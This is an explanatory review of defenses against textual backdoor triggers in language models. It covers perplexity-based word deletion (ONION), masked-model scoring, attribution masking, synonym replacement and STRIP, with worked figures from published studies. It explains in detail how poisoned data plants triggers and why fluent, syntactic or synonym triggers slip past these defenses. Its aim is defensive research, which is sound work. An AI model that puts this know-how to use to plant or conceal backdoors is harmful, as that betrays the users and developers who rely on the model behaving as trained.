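# Perplexity, outlier-word and paraphrase defenses against textual backdoor triggers

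## What is a textual backdoor trigger, and what can a defender do to the input?

A backdoor in a language model is behavior that someone planted during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. The model classifies reviews or answers questions as a model without a backdoor would, but when the trigger is present it does what the attacker chose, such as labeling every film review "negative" or complying with a request it would otherwise refuse. The trigger can be an added word or sentence, but it can also be a grammatical structure or writing style. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers both cases in its *backdoor pattern* entry, which describes the trigger as "a transformation or insertion" applied to the data.

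Defenders who suspect a backdoor can clean the training data or repair the model's weights, if they have access to them. Otherwise, they can change the input text. Most input-level defenses either delete words that make a sentence look improbable or paraphrase the text in the hope of removing the trigger.

### How poisoned examples plant a trigger

The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning. Take a model that learns to label film reviews as positive or negative from a set D of sentences x, each with its correct label y. The attacker picks some of these pairs, works the trigger into each sentence to make x\*, and replaces the label with the target label y\*. The model then trains in the ordinary way on a mixture, which Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, write as

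D′ = (D − {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : i ∈ I\*}) ∪ D\*

where I\* lists the examples the attacker took and D\* holds their altered versions.

The altered sentences have little in common except the trigger and the label. Many of them praise a film but carry the label "negative", so praise no longer predicts the label in these examples. The trigger always does, so training strengthens the connection between the two. The untouched examples preserve the model's normal behavior. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes triggers as task-irrelevant features. A stock sentence inserted into a review, for example, has no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film, so the attacker can attach any label to it without disturbing what the model has learned about opinions.

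Classification experiments often alter a large share of the training data. *Hidden Killer* poisoned 20 to 30% of its training examples, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) relabels 10% of the examples outside the target class. Poisoning a large model takes a far smaller share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

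### The same sentence with four triggers

*Hidden Killer* illustrates three kinds of trigger using one sentence about tennis. The table adds a fourth kind, a change of style, with a biblical-style example made up for comparison.

| Trigger | The tennis sentence | What the poisoned examples share |
|---|---|---|
| None | You get very excited every time you watch a tennis match | Nothing |
| Rare word | You get very excited every time you bb watch a tennis match | The string "bb" |
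| Fixed sentence | … every time you watch a tennis match no cross, no crown | The same four words |
| Syntax | When you watch the tennis game, you're very excited | A subordinate clause at the front |
| Style | And whensoever thou beholdest the tennis, thy heart is exceeding glad | Biblical diction |

Rare words and fixed sentences are insertion triggers, which the attacker adds to an otherwise ordinary text. A syntactic trigger is a particular order of clauses, so the words differ from one poisoned example to the next and a reader can't point to anything added. A style trigger is less specific still, because it doesn't fix the clause order either. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, a style-transfer model rewrites "This is an infuriating film" as "How dreadful this movie is", which no reader would find suspicious.

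Papers usually call the rare-word attack BadNet, the fixed-sentence attack InsertSent or AddSent, the syntactic attack Hidden Killer or SynBkd, and the style attack StyleBkd. These types of attack come from work on small classifiers, but they remain the standard test. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) uses word, style and syntax triggers against chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

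### Two numbers, and why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Researchers report a backdoored model's clean accuracy (CACC) and attack success rate (ASR). CACC is its accuracy on inputs without a trigger. ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. To measure ASR for a classifier, researchers add the trigger to examples whose true label is not the target label and count how many the model gives the target label.

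The *Hidden Killer* results for BERT, a small language model from Google that researchers often adapt to classification, show why an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal a backdoor. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the model reached 92.20% accuracy without a backdoor. With one, it reached 90.88% for the rare word, 90.82% for the fixed sentence and 90.93% for the syntactic trigger, with ASRs of 100%, 100% and 98.18% respectively. The accuracies are close partly because the experimenters chose the amount of poison to keep the drop under two points. A real attacker would do the same, and a user who has only the backdoored model can't compare its accuracy with that of a clean one.

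Repeating ordinary tests rarely helps. If an ordinary prompt sets off the backdoor with probability q, repeating it R times exposes the backdoor with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴿ, which stays near zero when q does. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested six backdoored models with twenty everyday prompts each, and repetition exposed a backdoor in one of the 120 model-prompt pairs. Feeding each answer back in as the next prompt exposed five of the six models. But 80% of the fine-tuning examples were backdoor examples, so these models may have drifted toward the planted behavior more readily than a carefully poisoned model would. Guessing the trigger is also difficult. Souly and colleagues tested phrases that resembled the real trigger without matching it, and the models mostly behaved normally.

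A defense has to keep ASR low and clean accuracy high, because either is easy to achieve alone. Blanking every input, for example, would stop any trigger but make the model useless. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports that RAP, a method that rejects suspicious inputs, cut the ASR of the syntactic trigger on SST-2 from 86.08% to 31.58%. But on an unattacked model, RAP lowered clean accuracy from 91.10% to 45.74% because it rejected so many harmless sentences.

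A defense need not bring the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, because a classifier makes mistakes even without a backdoor, and a clumsy paraphrase or an irrelevant sentence causes more of them. Cui and colleagues found ASRs of around 20% on models trained without poisoned data. When they removed every poisoned example before training, the ASR was still 12.28% for the rare word, 15.35% for the fixed sentence, 32.46% for the syntactic trigger and 29.02% for the style trigger. So a defense that lowers the ASR to 32% has done about as well as perfect data cleaning if the trigger is syntactic, but has left a good part of the backdoor working if the trigger is a rare word.

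The definitions are different for chat models. Iwahana and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model does not refuse a harmful request that contains the trigger, and they detect refusals by keywords. A garbled or evasive reply can therefore count as a successful attack. This matters for defenses that alter the text, because a damaged request may well produce a garbled reply.

### The defender who receives a finished model

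A defender's options depend on where the poison was introduced. Cui and colleagues distinguish attackers who release a poisoned dataset, a poisoned general pre-trained model, or a poisoned model already tuned for a task. A defender who trains a model on a suspect dataset can search the data and remove the poisoned examples. That isn't possible for a defender who downloads a finished model, because the backdoor is already in the weights and the training data usually stays with whoever trained it.

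Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) designed *ONION*, a word-deletion defense, for people who receive an already trained model. They argued that this situation had become the more common one as people came to rely on other people's models and paid interfaces. Hasan and Hossain (2026) describe the same kind of user, who has no training data or clean copy of the weights and doesn't know the trigger. A recipient who has the weights can still try to remove the backdoor by retraining, as Iwahana and colleagues do. A customer who uses the model through a paid interface generally cannot, and controls only the input and how to interpret the output.

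Such a defender can still use a second language model or a translation system that the attacker has presumably not touched. Many methods also use a small set of clean examples to set the threshold for suspicion. Because these defenses need so little, they also work for people who trained the model themselves, which is why Cui and colleagues list them as usable in all three situations.

With a suspect text in hand, the defender can delete, rewrite or reject.

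A defender can delete the part of the input that looks like a trigger and pass the rest to the model. If the method finds "bb" in the tennis sentence, deleting it restores the original exactly, and no other response works as well. Deletion doesn't work when the trigger is the order of the clauses, because there is no added text to remove.

Rewriting replaces the whole text with another that has the same meaning, for example by translating it into another language and back (back-translation). The defender does not need to know whether the text contains a trigger or where it is. However, harmless texts are rewritten too. If one input in a thousand carries a trigger, the other 999 are still reworded, some of them incorrectly.

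Rejecting a text means refusing to process it. In principle this can stop any kind of trigger the defender can test for, including syntactic and stylistic ones, and it never alters the texts it accepts. But an honest user whose text is wrongly rejected gets no answer. Cui and colleagues classify rejecting texts as detection and changing them as correction. When they score a method, they count wrongly rejected inputs against clean accuracy.

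### Perplexity

To delete a suspicious word, the defender needs a measure of suspicion. The common choice is perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is to a language model. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing*, defines it as the inverse of the text's probability, normalized by the number of words N:

perplexity(w₁ … w_N) = P(w₁ … w_N)^(−1/N) = ( ∏ᵢ 1 / P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )^(1/N)

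Each factor is the probability the language model assigns to a word given the words before it. The product shrinks as a text gets longer, so taking the N-th root makes texts of different lengths comparable.

Suppose a language model gives the four words of a short text the probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the text's perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a series of choices among four equally likely words. If someone inserts a fifth word with probability 1/1024 and the other probabilities stay the same, the product becomes 1/262,144 and the perplexity rises to the fifth root of 262,144, about 12.1. Removing the word brings the perplexity back to 4, and ONION uses the size of that drop as the word's suspicion score. In a real sentence, the inserted word would also change the probabilities of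 the words after it.

Perplexity is a weaker signal of a trigger in longer texts, because one unlikely word changes it less. In a forty-word text with a perplexity of 4, for example, a word of probability 1/1024 raises the perplexity only to about 4.6.

Perplexity also depends on the language model as much as on the text. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter reports perplexities of 962, 170 and 109 for the same newspaper articles, from three simple models that used progressively more context. According to the chapter, a model trained on one kind of writing also predicts other kinds badly, so dialect, jargon or an unusual surname can look as suspicious to a defender as a trigger.

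### Two assumptions

Perplexity-based deletion relies on the assumption that a trigger makes text less fluent. The evidence for this is good for rare words. In *Hidden Killer*, ordinary SST-2 sentences had an average perplexity of 224.36 under GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and sentences with rare words inserted averaged 302.28. Cui and colleagues found that perplexity rose by an average of 413 for the rare-word trigger and 228 for the style trigger.

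The syntactic trigger lowers perplexity instead. In *Hidden Killer*, sentences with this trigger averaged 186.72, below the ordinary ones, and Cui and colleagues measured a fall of 167. Some of this drop comes from selection, since the *Hidden Killer* attack discards paraphrases with very high perplexity before training. Results for the fixed-sentence trigger conflict. *Hidden Killer* reports an average of 249.19, slightly above normal, while Cui and colleagues report a fall of 142. Perplexity is an average over words, so adding a fluent stock sentence to a short, quirky review can lower it. Whether it rises or falls depends on the added sentence and the text around it.

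Paraphrase defenses instead assume that a trigger does not survive rewording. This is plausible for "bb", which has no meaning for a translator to preserve. It is less safe for "no cross, no crown", a proverb that a good translator might carry into another language and back nearly intact. Rewording may not affect the syntactic trigger at all, because "When you watch the tennis game, you're very excited" can change most of its words and still open with a "when" clause.

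## How does ONION decide which words to delete?

ONION leaves out each word of a text in turn and measures how much more probable the rest becomes. Qi and colleagues designed it when nearly every known textual backdoor attack inserted a word or sentence without regard to context. Their example is "I really love cf this 3D movie", where "cf" is the trigger.

### From perplexity to a deletion

Qi and colleagues used GPT-2 as the language model. For a text of n words, ONION computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole text, then the perplexity pᵢ of the text without its i-th word, for every word in turn. Each word gets the suspicion score

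fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold t and passes the remaining text to the classifier. It scores every word against the complete text before deleting any, and it doesn't rescore the text after a deletion.

Qi and colleagues printed some of the film-review sentences from their tests, with the scores of the words that ONION deleted:

| Sentence | Deleted triggers | Deleted ordinary words |
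|---|---|---|
| Nicely serves as an examination of a society mn in transition | mn (148.78) | None |
| Jagger the actor is someone you want to tq see again | tq (211.49) | Jagger (85.85) |
| A soggy … yarn that ends up mb being even dumber than its title | mb (86.88) | A (4.05) |
| The movie exists for its soccer action and its fine acting | None present | soccer (86.90) |
| Gangs of New York is an unapologetic mess … | None present | Gangs (1.5), mess (2.42) |

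The ordinary word "soccer" scored slightly higher than the trigger "mb", so any threshold that deleted "mb" would also have deleted "soccer". Deleting "soccer" does little harm because the sentence still praises the film, but deleting "mess" removes the word that expresses the reviewer's opinion.

ONION runs the language model n + 1 times on a text of n words, once on the whole text and once on each shortened copy. Each copy has n − 1 words, so GPT-2 processes n + n(n − 1) = n² words in all. This is 121 words for the eleven-word soccer sentence and about 52,000 for a review of 228 words. In practice the delay grows much more slowly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, measured 0.99 seconds per text on SST-2, where texts average 19 words, and 1.98 seconds on IMDB, where film reviews average 228. Presumably the hardware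 processed many of the shortened copies at once.

The threshold t is the only setting. Qi and colleagues lowered it as far as they could without reducing the classifier's accuracy on a set of clean examples. Li and colleagues did the same but allowed accuracy to fall by up to two percentage points. A defender with no clean examples can set t to 0, which is also the default in the *Defender* module of OpenBackdoor, a toolkit for testing backdoor attacks and defenses. The scoring rule has changed little. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes a baseline that still uses GPT-2 and the same difference in perplexity, but takes the highest word score as a measure of how suspicious the whole text is.

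### When a word's score is positive

It helps to count perplexity in bits. A word of probability 1/2ᵏ costs k bits, and a text's perplexity is 2 raised to its average cost per word. Suppose a text of n words averages B bits a word, and one of its words costs b bits. Deleting that word saves b bits but also changes the cost of the words after it. If they cost c bits more without it, the suspicion score works out as

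f = p₀ × (1 − 2^(−(b − c − B)/(n − 1)))

The score is positive exactly when b − c is greater than B. With t = 0, ONION therefore deletes a word if its own surprisal, minus the amount by which it lowers the surprisal of later words, is above that of the average word. Most ordinary words make later words much easier to predict. Without "New", for example, GPT-2 would find "York" much harder to predict, so c is large and ONION keeps "New". The trigger "mn" doesn't make later words easier to predict, and its c may even be negative, because "in transition" follows "society" more naturally than it follows "mn".

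Under this formula, an outlier word's score also falls quickly as the text gets longer. If c is 0, a 10-bit word scores 8.1 among four words averaging 2 bits each, 2.6 among ten such words, 1.2 among twenty and 0.6 among forty. Among 228 words, the length of an average IMDB review, it scores 0.1. A threshold of 1 would catch the word among twenty others but miss it among forty. When Li and colleagues tried ONION on IMDB, ASR fell by an average of only 0.14 points, which they also attributed to document length.

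Scores also scale with p₀, the perplexity of the whole text. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) reports an average perplexity of 295.63 for ordinary SST-2 sentences and 51.96 for AG News, a news-topic dataset. At those perplexities, a word for which b − c is 10 bits above average scores about 94 in a nineteen-word review sentence and about 10 in a thirty-two-word news text. A threshold tuned on film reviews could therefore miss most triggers in news. Only a threshold of zero has the same meaning for every text, because neither length nor overall perplexity can change the sign of a score.

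Measuring perplexity over short stretches of text can limit the dilution. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter that averages the log-probabilities inside windows of a fixed size. In a ten-word window with nine ordinary 2-bit words and one 10-bit outlier, the perplexity is about 7 instead of 4, however long the document is. The filter was meant to catch the gibberish that automated attacks on chat models produce, and the paper warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity too.

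### The first evaluation

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on BERT and on a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. They tested BERT both directly after the poisoned training and after further training on clean data. The three datasets were SST-2, AG News and OffensEval, a set of Twitter posts that the classifier labels as offensive or not.

The five attacks tested all inserted text. Three inserted rare, medium-frequency and high-frequency words, respectively. A fourth, RIPPLES, also inserted rare words but changed the training so that the backdoor would survive later training on clean data. It was used only on the BERT model that received this later training. The fifth inserted a fixed sentence. The word attacks inserted one trigger word in each SST-2 text, three in each OffensEval text and five in each AG News text.

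Across all 39 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack, ONION reduced ASR by an average of 56 points and clean accuracy by 0.99, but the reduction in ASR varied widely. The table shows the ASR that remained after ONION with a tuned threshold, for BERT without further clean training. Before the defense, ASR was above 93% in every case shown.

| Trigger | SST-2 | OffensEval | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
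| Rare words | 40.30% | 52.67% | 52.29% |
| Medium-frequency words | 32.85% | 22.52% | 13.45% |
| High-frequency words | 38.57% | 23.33% | 13.29% |
| Fixed sentence | 75.60% | 58.67% | 36.61% |

Rare words should be the easiest triggers to spot, so it is odd that they worked so well for the attacker. The threshold partly explains this. When Qi and colleagues also ran ONION on SST-2 with t = 0, the ASR of the rare-word trigger fell by 84.40 points instead of 59.70. This was the largest fall, as expected, followed by 79.53 points for medium-frequency words and 62.87 for high-frequency words. Across all the SST-2 tests, setting t to 0 lowered ASR by 57.62 points and clean accuracy by 2.15, while the tuned thresholds lowered them by about 44 and 1.4. A defender who cares more about stopping the backdoor than about a point of accuracy should therefore set t to 0, at least on text like this.

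The number of triggers in a text probably matters too. A made-up word like "bb" appears in the training data only as a trigger, so a single one left in the text may be enough to set off the backdoor. A common word used as a trigger also appears in many ordinary examples with correct labels, so the classifier may have learned to respond only to several such words together. In an example from *IMBERT* (2023), the poisoned sentence "a solid examination of the bb male midlife mn crisis mb" contains three triggers. ONION deletes "mn" and "mb" along with the harmless "male" and "crisis", but leaves "bb", and the attack still succeeds.

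### Where the surviving attacks come from

Qi and colleagues counted the words ONION deleted from each of 912 SST-2 sentences containing a single rare-word trigger.

| What ONION deleted | Sentences | Given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger not deleted | 222 | 100% |
| Trigger only | 330 | 14.85% |
| Trigger and one ordinary word | 180 | 15.00% |
| Trigger and two ordinary words | 93 | 24.73% |
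| Trigger and three ordinary words | 45 | 26.67% |
| Trigger and four or more ordinary words | 42 | 33.33% |

ONION deleted the trigger from 690 sentences, and 18.12% of those still received the attacker's label. It missed the trigger in the other 222, and the attack succeeded on all of them, however many other words ONION had deleted. These 222 sentences account for almost two-thirds of the attack's 347 successes. The overall success rate across the 912 sentences was 38.05%, slightly below the 40.30% in the main results for the same setting.

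Much of the remaining 18.12% has nothing to do with the backdoor. For the 330 sentences where ONION deleted only the trigger, the classifier received the original text, so the 14.85% that got the target label were the classifier's own mistakes. If that rate applied to all 690 sentences, it would account for about four-fifths of the 18.12%. The rest could come from ONION deleting ordinary words, but sentences with several unusual words may also be harder to classify even without deletions.

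An error rate of 14.85% is high for a classifier that is about 91% accurate. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that a BERT model trained only on clean data gave the target label to 8.92% of SST-2 sentences with rare-word triggers. Cui and colleagues measured 12.28% after perfect data cleaning. The poisoned examples may have made Qi and colleagues' classifier more likely to predict the target label even without a trigger, but the three figures come from separately trained models and could differ for other reasons.

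Shen and colleagues recommend subtracting the clean model's rate from the poisoned model's to count only errors caused by the backdoor. By that measure, ONION with a tuned threshold reduced the backdoor's effect from about 91 points to about 29. With t = 0, the raw ASR on this test was 15.60%, of which the backdoor accounts for at most about 7 points.

Qi and colleagues reported that ONION found 75.66% of the trigger words (the recall), which matches the 690 of 912 in the table. They also reported that 56.19% of the words it deleted were triggers (the precision), and that it deleted 0.57 ordinary words per triggered sentence. Those last two figures don't match their own breakdown, which gives at least 703 ordinary words deleted, or 0.77 per sentence, and a precision below 50%. ONION therefore deleted more ordinary words than triggers, even though every sentence contained a trigger.

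### What the deletions cost on clean text

ONION left 71.2% of 1,821 ordinary SST-2 sentences unchanged. It deleted one or more words, mostly rare ones, from the others, for an average of 0.63 words per sentence across the whole set. Qi and colleagues concluded that the number of deleted words did not seem to correlate with accuracy.

Their figures suggest otherwise. The classifier was right on 90.29% of the unchanged sentences, 83.26% of those that lost one word and 80.43% of those that lost two. It was right on only half of the twelve that lost seven or more. (The first figure may be a misprint, because the rows average 87.8% and the stated total is 89.95%. A value of 93.29% would make them agree and widen the gap.)

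Deletion caused only part of this difference. Clean accuracy fell by 0.94 points in this test, or about 17 sentences. The classifier gives the same answer to an unchanged text, so all of that loss must come from the 524 sentences that ONION changed, which lowers accuracy on those sentences by about 3 points. The rest of the gap must have existed before the deletions, because the classifier is less accurate on sentences with unusual words.

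So an average loss of about one point means a larger loss for people whose writing contains many unusual words, and the average for film reviews doesn't show how much larger.

### Why a fixed sentence is harder to remove

Of the insertion triggers tested on SST-2, ONION handled the fixed sentence worst, reducing the attack success rate on BERT only from 100% to 75.60%. Setting the threshold to 0 made no difference, presumably because tuning had already set it to 0.

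This happens because the words of a fluent sentence predict one another. Suppose we add a stock four-word sentence to the earlier four-word text, which has 2 bits a word. The first added word adds 10 bits, because nothing leads up to it. The other three add only 2 bits each, because each follows naturally from the one before. The text's perplexity rises from 4 to 8.

ONION deletes one word at a time. If it deletes the first word, the second becomes the unexpected opening, with a surprisal of 10 bits. The perplexity is then 8.8, so the first word's score is −0.8. Deleting either of the two middle words makes the next word harder to predict. If the next word's surprisal rises from 2 bits to 5, the perplexity is 11.9 and the deleted word scores −3.9. Deleting the last word also gives −0.8. Every score is negative, so ONION keeps all four words, although deleting the whole sentence would bring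 the perplexity back to 4.

Lowering the threshold below 0 would catch some of these words, but it would also delete words that make ordinary text more fluent. *TrapVLA* (2026) tested ONION on fluent triggers in written instructions for robots. ONION removed at least one trigger word from 2.7% of the triggered instructions at t = 0 and from 56.8% at t = −5. At t = −5, however, it also altered 94.6% of the clean instructions. ONION did not remove a whole trigger at any threshold.

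Defenses that use signals other than perplexity can have the same weakness. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes one that deletes words one at a time and checks whether the suspect model's answer changes, and notes that it can't handle triggers of more than one word. When any part of a trigger is enough to set off the backdoor, deleting a single word doesn't change the answer.

A method that deletes several words together could in principle remove the sentence. Qi and colleagues tried two such methods in an appendix. Their genetic algorithm starts with sixty copies of the text, each with some words deleted at random. It then combines pairs of copies, favoring those with the greatest fall in perplexity, and deletes one more word from each result, for up to twenty rounds. The other method, particle swarm optimization, searches for a good set of deletions in a similar way. Qi and colleagues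 concluded that neither did better overall than ONION and that both took much longer.

That judgment is fair for the swarm but too harsh for the genetic algorithm. Against the fixed sentence on BERT, the genetic algorithm cut ASR by 83.95 points on OffensEval and 91.31 on AG News, compared with 41.33 and 63.39 for ONION. On SST-2 the gain was small, 29.10 points against 24.40. Averaged over all 39 combinations, the genetic algorithm lowered ASR by about 71 points, compared with 56 for ONION, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points instead of 1. The fixed sentence is therefore more of a problem for single-word deletion than for perplexity itself, though the better search is also slower.

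### The comparison with BKI

Qi and colleagues found only one earlier defense designed for textual backdoors, Backdoor Keyword Identification (BKI). Chen and Dai (2020) designed it in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* for people who have the poisoned training data and can retrain the model.

BKI looks for words with an unusually large effect on the classifier, however natural they look. An LSTM updates an internal state, a list of numbers, after each word it reads. BKI gives a word a high score if reading it changes the state a lot, and if removing it changes the final state a lot. It keeps the five highest-scoring words from each training example and ranks them across the dataset by average score and frequency. It then treats the top-ranked word as part of the trigger, discards every example that has that word among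 its five, and retrains the classifier on the rest.

This worked well in Chen and Dai's own tests, which used six trigger sentences on each of four datasets. BKI removed at least 91% of the poisoned examples in every test, and over 90% of the examples it removed were poisoned. BKI can handle sentence triggers because it needs to recognize only one word of the trigger to find the examples that contain the trigger.

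Qi and colleagues compared the two defenses on SST-2, where BKI did much worse than in Chen and Dai's tests. On average, BKI lowered ASR by 16.07 points and clean accuracy by 0.87 points, while ONION lowered them by 44.43 and 1.41 points. ONION lowered ASR more than BKI against every attack, including the fixed sentence, where the reductions on BERT were 24.40 points for ONION and 13.52 for BKI.

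Several differences between the tests may explain BKI's poor results. Chen and Dai assumed a single trigger, but the example sentences printed by Qi and colleagues contain "mn", "mb" and "tq", so discarding the examples with one of these words would leave those with the others to plant the backdoor. Chen and Dai's texts were also longer, averaging from 46 to 272 words, while BKI's five keywords make up about a quarter of a typical SST-2 sentence. BKI also calculated its scores from the internal workings of an LSTM, which BERT doesn't have. ONION did better than BKI on short texts with a varied trigger, but the comparison covers only one dataset.

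BKI has an advantage when the defender can choose between cleaning the training data and cleaning the input. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues used ONION to delete outlier words from the training examples. This worked very well against word triggers, but it lowered BERT's ASR by only 2.97 points against the fixed-sentence trigger, while BKI lowered it by 13.52. ONION left some of the sentence's words in the poisoned examples, and the classifier learned those as the trigger. BKI avoids this because it removes the whole example.

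### The limits that the designers conceded

Qi and colleagues named three kinds of trigger that ONION would struggle to stop: inserted sentences written to fit their context, sentence structures, and substituted words. In each case b − c is unlikely to stand out. A sentence that fits its context takes few bits to encode, and its words make one another more predictable. Replacing a word with a synonym adds no extra word, and deleting the synonym leaves a grammatical gap.

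ONION can miss an inserted word if it suits the text. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) used ordinary terms, such as "update" in a database task, as triggers for AI agents. When the researchers ranked the words of each instruction by suspicion score, the old trigger "cf" always came first, while the ordinary triggers ranked behind about 21 other words on average.

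## Have later versions and later tests of word deletion done better?

Several later defenses beat ONION on particular datasets or triggers, but none beat it everywhere, and ONION's own results vary widely. On long film reviews, for example, one team found that 8% of rare-word attacks still worked after ONION was applied, while another found that nearly all did. Most of these comparisons date from 2021 to 2023 and used BERT-sized classifiers. They are out of date for today's models, but they show what makes deletion succeed or fail.

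### Scoring words with a masked language model

GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it. BERT learned by filling in blanks, so it can use the words on both sides. Roh, Cheng and Fang (2022), in *MSDT*, rebuilt ONION around this ability. Their score for a text W is

PLL(W) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | the rest of W)

MSDT scores a text by hiding each word in turn and adding up the log-probabilities that BERT gives the hidden words. It scores every copy of the text with one word missing, then averages the scores. It deletes a word if the score of the copy without it differs from the average by at least a set amount.

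Because PLL is a sum, one outlier word changes it about as much in a long text as in a short one, which avoids the dilution that weakens ONION. But the rule counts differences in either direction, so it can delete a word whose removal makes the text much less natural, such as "New" in "New York", which ONION would keep. MSDT also does far more computation because it hides each word in turn in every shortened copy. A nineteen-word sentence takes 342 runs of BERT, compared with 20 runs of GPT-2 for ONION.

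Roh and colleagues tested only rare-word triggers, inserting one in each SST-2 sentence and five in each text from AG News and DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset. The table shows how many points each defense lowered the attack success rate (ASR) and the clean accuracy.

| Dataset | ASR cut, ONION | ASR cut, MSDT | Accuracy lost, ONION | Accuracy lost, MSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 84.4 | 79.5 | 1.93 | 0.04 |
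| AG News | 47.7 | 78.0 | 0.44 | 11.33 |
| DBpedia | 42.3 | 84.0 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

The AG News comparison is unfair to ONION. Roh and colleagues wrote that they set ONION's threshold to 0 throughout, but their AG News figures match the ones Qi and colleagues got with a threshold tuned to protect accuracy, while MSDT lost 11 points of accuracy. The DBpedia result is better evidence, because MSDT removed twice as much of the attack as ONION did, with nearly the same loss of accuracy.

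MSDT can also be more selective. In an SST-2 example with the trigger "tq" inserted into the film title "I am Sam", ONION deleted "tq", "i", "am", "sam", "clue" and the full stop, while MSDT deleted only "tq". But MSDT's thresholds were 19 for SST-2 and 8 for the other two datasets, and Roh and colleagues didn't explain how a defender who has never seen the trigger would choose them. MSDT would probably struggle with a fixed sentence used as a trigger too, since it still removes one word at a time and BERT can predict each word of a fluent sentence from the words on both sides.

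### Hiding the words that drive the prediction

ONION looks for triggers without using the classifier it protects. Li and colleagues reasoned that a trigger must strongly influence the classifier's decision, because it overrides the rest of the text. Their method, AttDef, identifies the words that contributed most to the prediction.

AttDef first checks the input with ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that another model has swapped into a text. If ELECTRA flags nothing, the input goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise, AttDef divides the classifier's score for the predicted label among the parts of the network that produced it, layer by layer, until each word has a share. It replaces every word whose share exceeds a threshold with a neutral placeholder and runs the classifier again. Unlike deletion, this keeps the other words in their original positions.

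Li and colleagues tested both defenses against three kinds of word trigger and a fixed-sentence trigger. They set each threshold so that accuracy on clean validation data fell by at most two points. OLID is the collection of tweets used in OffensEval.

| Dataset | ASR cut, ONION | ASR cut, AttDef | Accuracy lost, ONION | Accuracy lost, AttDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 44.86 | 50.72 | 2.85 | 1.77 |
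| OLID | 63.50 | 24.37 | 0.54 | 1.14 |
| AG News | 68.90 | 66.94 | 2.60 | 1.99 |
| IMDB | 0.14 | 51.33 | 0.33 | 1.86 |
| Average | 44.35 | 48.34 | 1.58 | 1.69 |

AttDef's lead of four points comes entirely from IMDB. On the other three datasets, ONION cut ASR by an average of 59 points and AttDef by 47. The results for fixed sentences are more useful. AttDef cut ASR by an average of 50 points there, and ONION by 20. The words of a fluent sentence don't look improbable, but they still drive the prediction.

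AttDef did worst on tweets, each of which contained three trigger words. Li and colleagues suspected that the attribution was split among the triggers, so that no single word stood out. With one trigger per tweet, AttDef cut ASR by 60.73 points, still less than ONION's 69.03, and they concluded that the method is less reliable on informal writing. Against a trigger made of synonym substitutions, AttDef lowered an ASR of 92.25% by only 2.69 points.

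ELECTRA was supposed to avoid flagging harmless texts. It mostly did so on SST-2, where it flagged 24% of clean sentences, but it flagged 74% of clean tweets and 93% of clean IMDB reviews. AttDef was about three times as fast as ONION, but it has to trace a prediction back through the classifier's internal layers, so customers who can only reach the model through a paid API can't use it.

### Replacing words at random

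A defender can also change words without trying to find the trigger. Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022), in *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, replaced a random 30% of the words in each text, apart from function words, with synonyms from WordNet. They called this word synonym replacement (WSR). Their other defenses included deleting one character from 30% of the words, and hiding 30% of the words and letting BERT fill the gaps.

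They tested these on 5,000 Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw, a dataset for detecting toxic comments. The backdoor in their BERT classifier activated only when several ordinary words all appeared in the same comment.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | ASR | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.44% | 99.18% | – |
| ONION | 68.91% | 67.76% | 32.0 |
| WSR | 80.23% | 26.95% | 0.30 |
| WSR, matching parts of speech | 81.54% | 22.68% | 25.36 |
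| BERT fills the gaps | 81.19% | 34.76% | 37.48 |
| Deleting characters | 80.35% | 34.05% | 0.11 |

WSR clearly did best in this test, but the type of trigger helped it. The attacker required all the trigger words to be present so that ordinary text wouldn't activate the backdoor by accident, so replacing any one of them disables the trigger. If each word of a three-word trigger has a 30% chance of being replaced, all three survive with probability 0.7³, or 34%. Two of the random methods left an ASR almost exactly that high. A single-word trigger would survive 70% of the time, and a made-up string such as "tq" may have no synonym to replace it with.

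Random replacement also damages the text. In one example, "where you want to be" became "where you neediness to be". This hardly affects a classifier that detects insults, but it could greatly affect a model that has to follow the sentence as an instruction.

### STRIP, RAP and the objections to ONION

STRIP and RAP both rely on a backdoored model being unusually stubborn when a trigger is present. STRIP makes N copies of the input, replaces some words in each with words from other texts, and measures how much the classifier's answers vary. Its score is the average entropy of the predictions,

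H = (1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ −yᵢⁿ log yᵢⁿ

where yᵢⁿ is the probability of label i for copy n. A low H means that the classifier remained confident even though the text kept changing, so STRIP rejects the input.

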